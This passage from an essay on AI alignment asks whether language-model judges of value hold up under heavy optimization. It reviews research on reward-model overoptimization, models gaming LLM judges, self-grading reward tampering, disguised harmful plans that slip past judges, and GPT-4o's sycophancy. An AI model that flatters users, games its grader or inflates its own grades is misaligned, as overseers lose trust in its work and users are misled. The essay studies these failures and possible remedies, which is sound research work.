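However, some users didn't want to leave. Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from people who had come to depend on GPT-4o. Similarly, at least half of De Brigard's students wanted to stay in the machine when they imagined they already lived in it. If a company judged a chatbot only by the people who kept using it, their attachment would count in the chatbot's favor.

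The episode is fairly strong evidence against the optimists' fourth premise, that a model's judgments will determine what it does. GPT-4o had learned about eating disorders from a great deal of human writing, yet it wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for someone who appeared to have an eating disorder. The later improvements support a more modest optimism, since developers who measure sycophancy can reduce it, even when that leaves users somewhat less satisfied.

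OpenAI noticed the April update quickly because so much changed in a single weekend. An A/B test compares a new model with the one it would replace, so a company could release twenty versions in a row, each slightly more flattering than the last and preferred by users. A fixed set of sycophancy tests, with the same limit for every release, could catch this, like the safeguard that compared the town with its starting point.

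## Whether a learned judge of value survives strong optimization

Thumbs-up ratings are a poor measure of what is good for people, and they probably made GPT-4o more flattering. A language model that can explain what is wrong with forced bliss should be a much better measure, and Barnett proposed using such a model as a value function. In the simplest design, a planner writes candidate plans, the language model scores them, and the system carries out whichever plan scores highest. The scores would protect people only if the model could still recognize a bad plan after the planner had searched through an enormous number of plans.

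### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose one in every hundred plans for the nursing home amounts to secretly drugging the residents, and the judge catches 999 out of every 1,000 such plans. If the planner writes twenty plans, the chance that a drugging plan gets past the judge is about 1 in 5,000. If it writes ten million, about a hundred will get past, even though the judge is just as accurate. A drugging plan that looks harmless also appears to make residents happier than any garden or choir would, so the plans the judge wrongly approves will tend to rank highest, and one such mistake is enough for the system to choose a drugging plan.

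Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this kind of search affects quality. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the true value of an answer. They trained smaller judges on its preferences and used them for best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the judge picks its favorite. As n grew, the true value of the chosen answers rose at first and later fell. It closely followed the formula

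true value = d(a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the judge, and d is the square root of the divergence between the chosen answers and what the model would have written anyway. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| d | Answers searched | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
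| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

The value peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. At d = 10 the search does no better than taking the first answer, and beyond that it does worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers and used it to predict results for up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2, so the table's last two rows are far outside the range they tested. The value peaks much sooner with a worse judge. If b is 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 after about 1,400 answers. In their experiments, b fell steadily as the judges got larger.

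Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this logarithmic curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate judge.

Random error in the judge's scores can't explain the fall by itself. If the scores are true value plus equally variable random noise, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of any gain in score is a gain in true value, so the answers still improve. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge had learned from. In ordinary care records, for example, residents who smile more and complain less are usually better off. A judge that has learned this will score the choir correctly but misjudge a resident who smiles because of a drug.

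Their models were also too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and they warned that the formula might fail for models that could.

### What happens to current judges

Most of the recent experiments use mathematics because researchers can check the answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school math problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and then train on its verdicts. The share of answers it passed rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without reasoning first. In a test where the model could reason and began with 84 percent correct, the gap between passes and correct answers was only about 9 points, since there were fewer wrong answers to pass. A planner that mostly writes good plans would also give its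 judge fewer chances to be wrong, but a search for the highest score favors the bad plans that the judge overrates.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against eight judges. The judges accepted more and more answers, but the models' average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. One accepted solution correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but even the best of them accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training.

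Training doesn't expose a judge's flaws in order of seriousness. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a model produces each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 of their main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the flaw with the highest product.

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of answers, which can be misleading. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a respectable correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have. The judge was fairly good at recognizing which prompts had good answers overall, but often gave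 the same score to different answers to one prompt. In a test on pairs, having it compare the two answers directly raised this figure from 21 to 61 percent.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict do better on fixed tests, but the evidence is mixed on whether they are better to train against. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that training against judges that answered immediately produced better creative-writing models than training against reasoning judges in seven of eight matched comparisons. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that models learned to game immediate-answer judges of every size, while a stronger reference judge gave high ratings to models trained against reasoning judges. When the researchers read those models' answers, they found misleading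 ones that fooled both the reference judge and other strong judges. Raychev and colleagues also used a language model as their reference judge, so some of their better models may only have been better at getting high ratings from it.

### The same bliss under another description

In the nursing home, the judge rejects a plan to drug the residents' tea. A plan further down the list would leave them in the same permanent bliss, but it is described as an "evening comfort therapy," a warm drink that every resident consents to on admission. The judge approves it because most people accept treatment that patients have agreed to. But the consent is a sentence on page 30 of the admission contract, some of the residents who signed have dementia, and after a month of the drink nobody wants to stop.

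If the judge had the information on page 30, it would probably reject the therapy for the same reason it rejected the drugged tea, so it isn't missing a value. Vetoing every plan that ends in bliss wouldn't solve the problem, because a resident in pain who understands the drug and asks for it has a good claim to it. The judge has to determine whether the consent is real, and it can't do that from the planner's description.

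The planner needn't be trying to deceive anyone. If it writes many versions of each plan and keeps the ones that score best, it will drop the versions that mention page 30. A disguised version can win even if it is rare. Suppose one plan in 10,000 describes the drug as consensual therapy, and the judge accepts 30% of those. Suppose also that one plan in 100 describes the drugging openly, and the judge accepts 0.1% of those. Multiplying the rates, as Lyu and colleagues did, shows that the judge accepts three times as many disguised plans as open ones.

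Language models may be better at judging consent than at checking math, so the error rates from mathematics don't apply directly. But a judge of a math solution makes mistakes even with all the information it needs, and the judge in the nursing home lacks some of that information because it hasn't seen the contract.

### When a model grades itself

A planner that controls the judge can get a high score without fooling it. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, using two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The title uses "wireheading" to mean reward tampering. Each model classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. After each answer it graded itself from 0 to 1, and the grade was its reward. A model that always gives itself a 1 therefore gets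 at least as much reward as one that grades itself honestly, however bad its work is.

The models' grades for their own work exceeded their actual accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. When an outside score set the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but it still got about 75 percent of the answers right. A model can therefore learn to inflate its grades and to do the task at the same time.

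In a control condition, the models still graded themselves, but an outside score set the reward. Their grades for summaries were still about 0.55 too high, while their grades in arithmetic and film reviews were about right or too low. Control over the reward therefore accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92 excess. Some of the rest may come from the scoring method, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary and so gives low marks to a good summary that uses different words. The difference between tasks is still worrying for a judge of human welfare, because whether a life is going well is much less clear-cut than the answer to an arithmetic problem.

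### Stopping early and using several judges

The simplest remedy is to stop optimizing before true value peaks. Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving far from the original model had the same effect on true value as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that the penalty didn't keep models from gaming their judges. Knowing when to stop is also hard, because the judge's score keeps rising after true value has begun to fall. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't find the best stopping point without correct answers to check against. For the nursing home, that would mean having a reliable measure of whether residents were better off, and with such a measure it would have little need for the judge.

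A developer might instead limit the optimization in advance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far one can safely optimize against a judge trained on M comparisons. They found that the greatest achievable gain in true value grows roughly as √(log M), and that the safe divergence grows as log M. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is close to log n, so searching ten times as many plans safely takes about ten times as many comparisons. But in their simplest case, increasing M from 300,000 to 3 million raises the upper limit on the improvement by only about 8 percent. Their experiments fitted the formula well, but again used a large model in place of people.

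Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze the average score of J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and correlate with one another by ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If ρ is 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it only to about 0.505σ². Averaging removes the judges' separate errors but leaves the shared ones. Comparing scores won't reveal a shared error, because it affects all the scores in the same way, so someone has to check the judges' verdicts against something else.

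Zhou tested a panel that passed an answer only if judges from three model families all accepted it. The panel passed 44 percent of a model's wrong answers before the model was trained against one judge, and 55 percent afterward. Current models also tend to agree on philosophical questions that divide people, so a panel of them may make the same mistakes about the value of bliss.

### People, critics and committed answers

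People can supply the outside check. An inspector who visits the nursing home can read the contract and ask residents what they think is in the tea. Fresh human ratings can also correct a judge as the planner's behavior changes. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, that retraining the judge k times in equal steps during optimization would raise the final value by b·d·ln k, with b taken from the reinforcement learning formula. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from eight to sixteen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes the benefit of repeated retraining as real but diminishing.

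Human raters also make mistakes. In an early experiment that Africa and Ting describe, a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and others showing that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but false answers. An inspector who reads only the planner's reports can be misled in the same way as the learned judge.

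The judge may also do better if it has to commit to its own answer before using the one it is judging. In Zhou's tests on math problems, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2 percent when it had to commit to its own answer first. A judge of care plans could similarly write down what residents would need to know, and who would need to agree, before reading the plan. It would then notice that the plan doesn't say how the home obtained consent. But the method might also reject good plans, because a good evening in a nursing home can take many forms, while a math problem has one right answer.

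Another approach is to train a critic to argue against the plan. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model both to solve hard math problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker model judging the exchange. The solver soon learned to fool the judge when there was no critic, but with one, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. The critic also raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, about 45 percent of the gain from training on the correct answers, which reached 77.3 percent. In early runs, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. Within that limit, a critic of the comfort therapy could ask when the residents had signed and what they understood, but someone would still have to find out the answers.

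### Acting without maximizing a score

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that developers should abandon designs in which a planner seeks the highest score from a grader. Such a planner searches for any plan the grader will score highly, including plans that fool it, so the grader has to withstand that search. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of comparable intelligence, and he thought that cleverer graders, or more of them, would complicate the design without fixing it.

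Turner compares two imaginary children. One wants above all to do what his mother would judge to be hard work, so he has a reason to fool her. The other wants to work hard. When his friends start talking about a video game before math class, he expects that listening would distract him later, so he walks away. He considers a few possible actions and picks one that serves what he cares about, without searching for the plan that he or anyone else would rate most highly. Someone could still deceive him, but he isn't looking for ways to deceive himself. A nursing-home AI of this kind would think of the garden and the choir and improve them, without searching through ten million descriptions of a warm drink.

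The argument doesn't rule out using a judge in training. Rewards change how a model behaves, but the model doesn't necessarily come to pursue them, so a model trained on a judge's scores could turn out like either child. The experiments on o3 are discouraging, since later versions stuck more closely than earlier ones to what they thought their grader would reward. Critics of Turner's view also doubt that developers can avoid having systems search for plans that a judge rates highly. If a task is new and there is no human behavior to imitate, a system may have to compare many plans using a learned estimate of their value.

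Turner's case for the second child relies on a detailed story about how he might think, and it has been tested much less than judges and critics have. Researchers could test it by giving two systems the same knowledge of the residents, training one to maximize a judge's score and the other to choose among a few sensible plans, and then letting both think for much longer. If Turner is right, the first system's plans should eventually get worse for the residents while its scores keep rising, but the second system's plans should not get worse.
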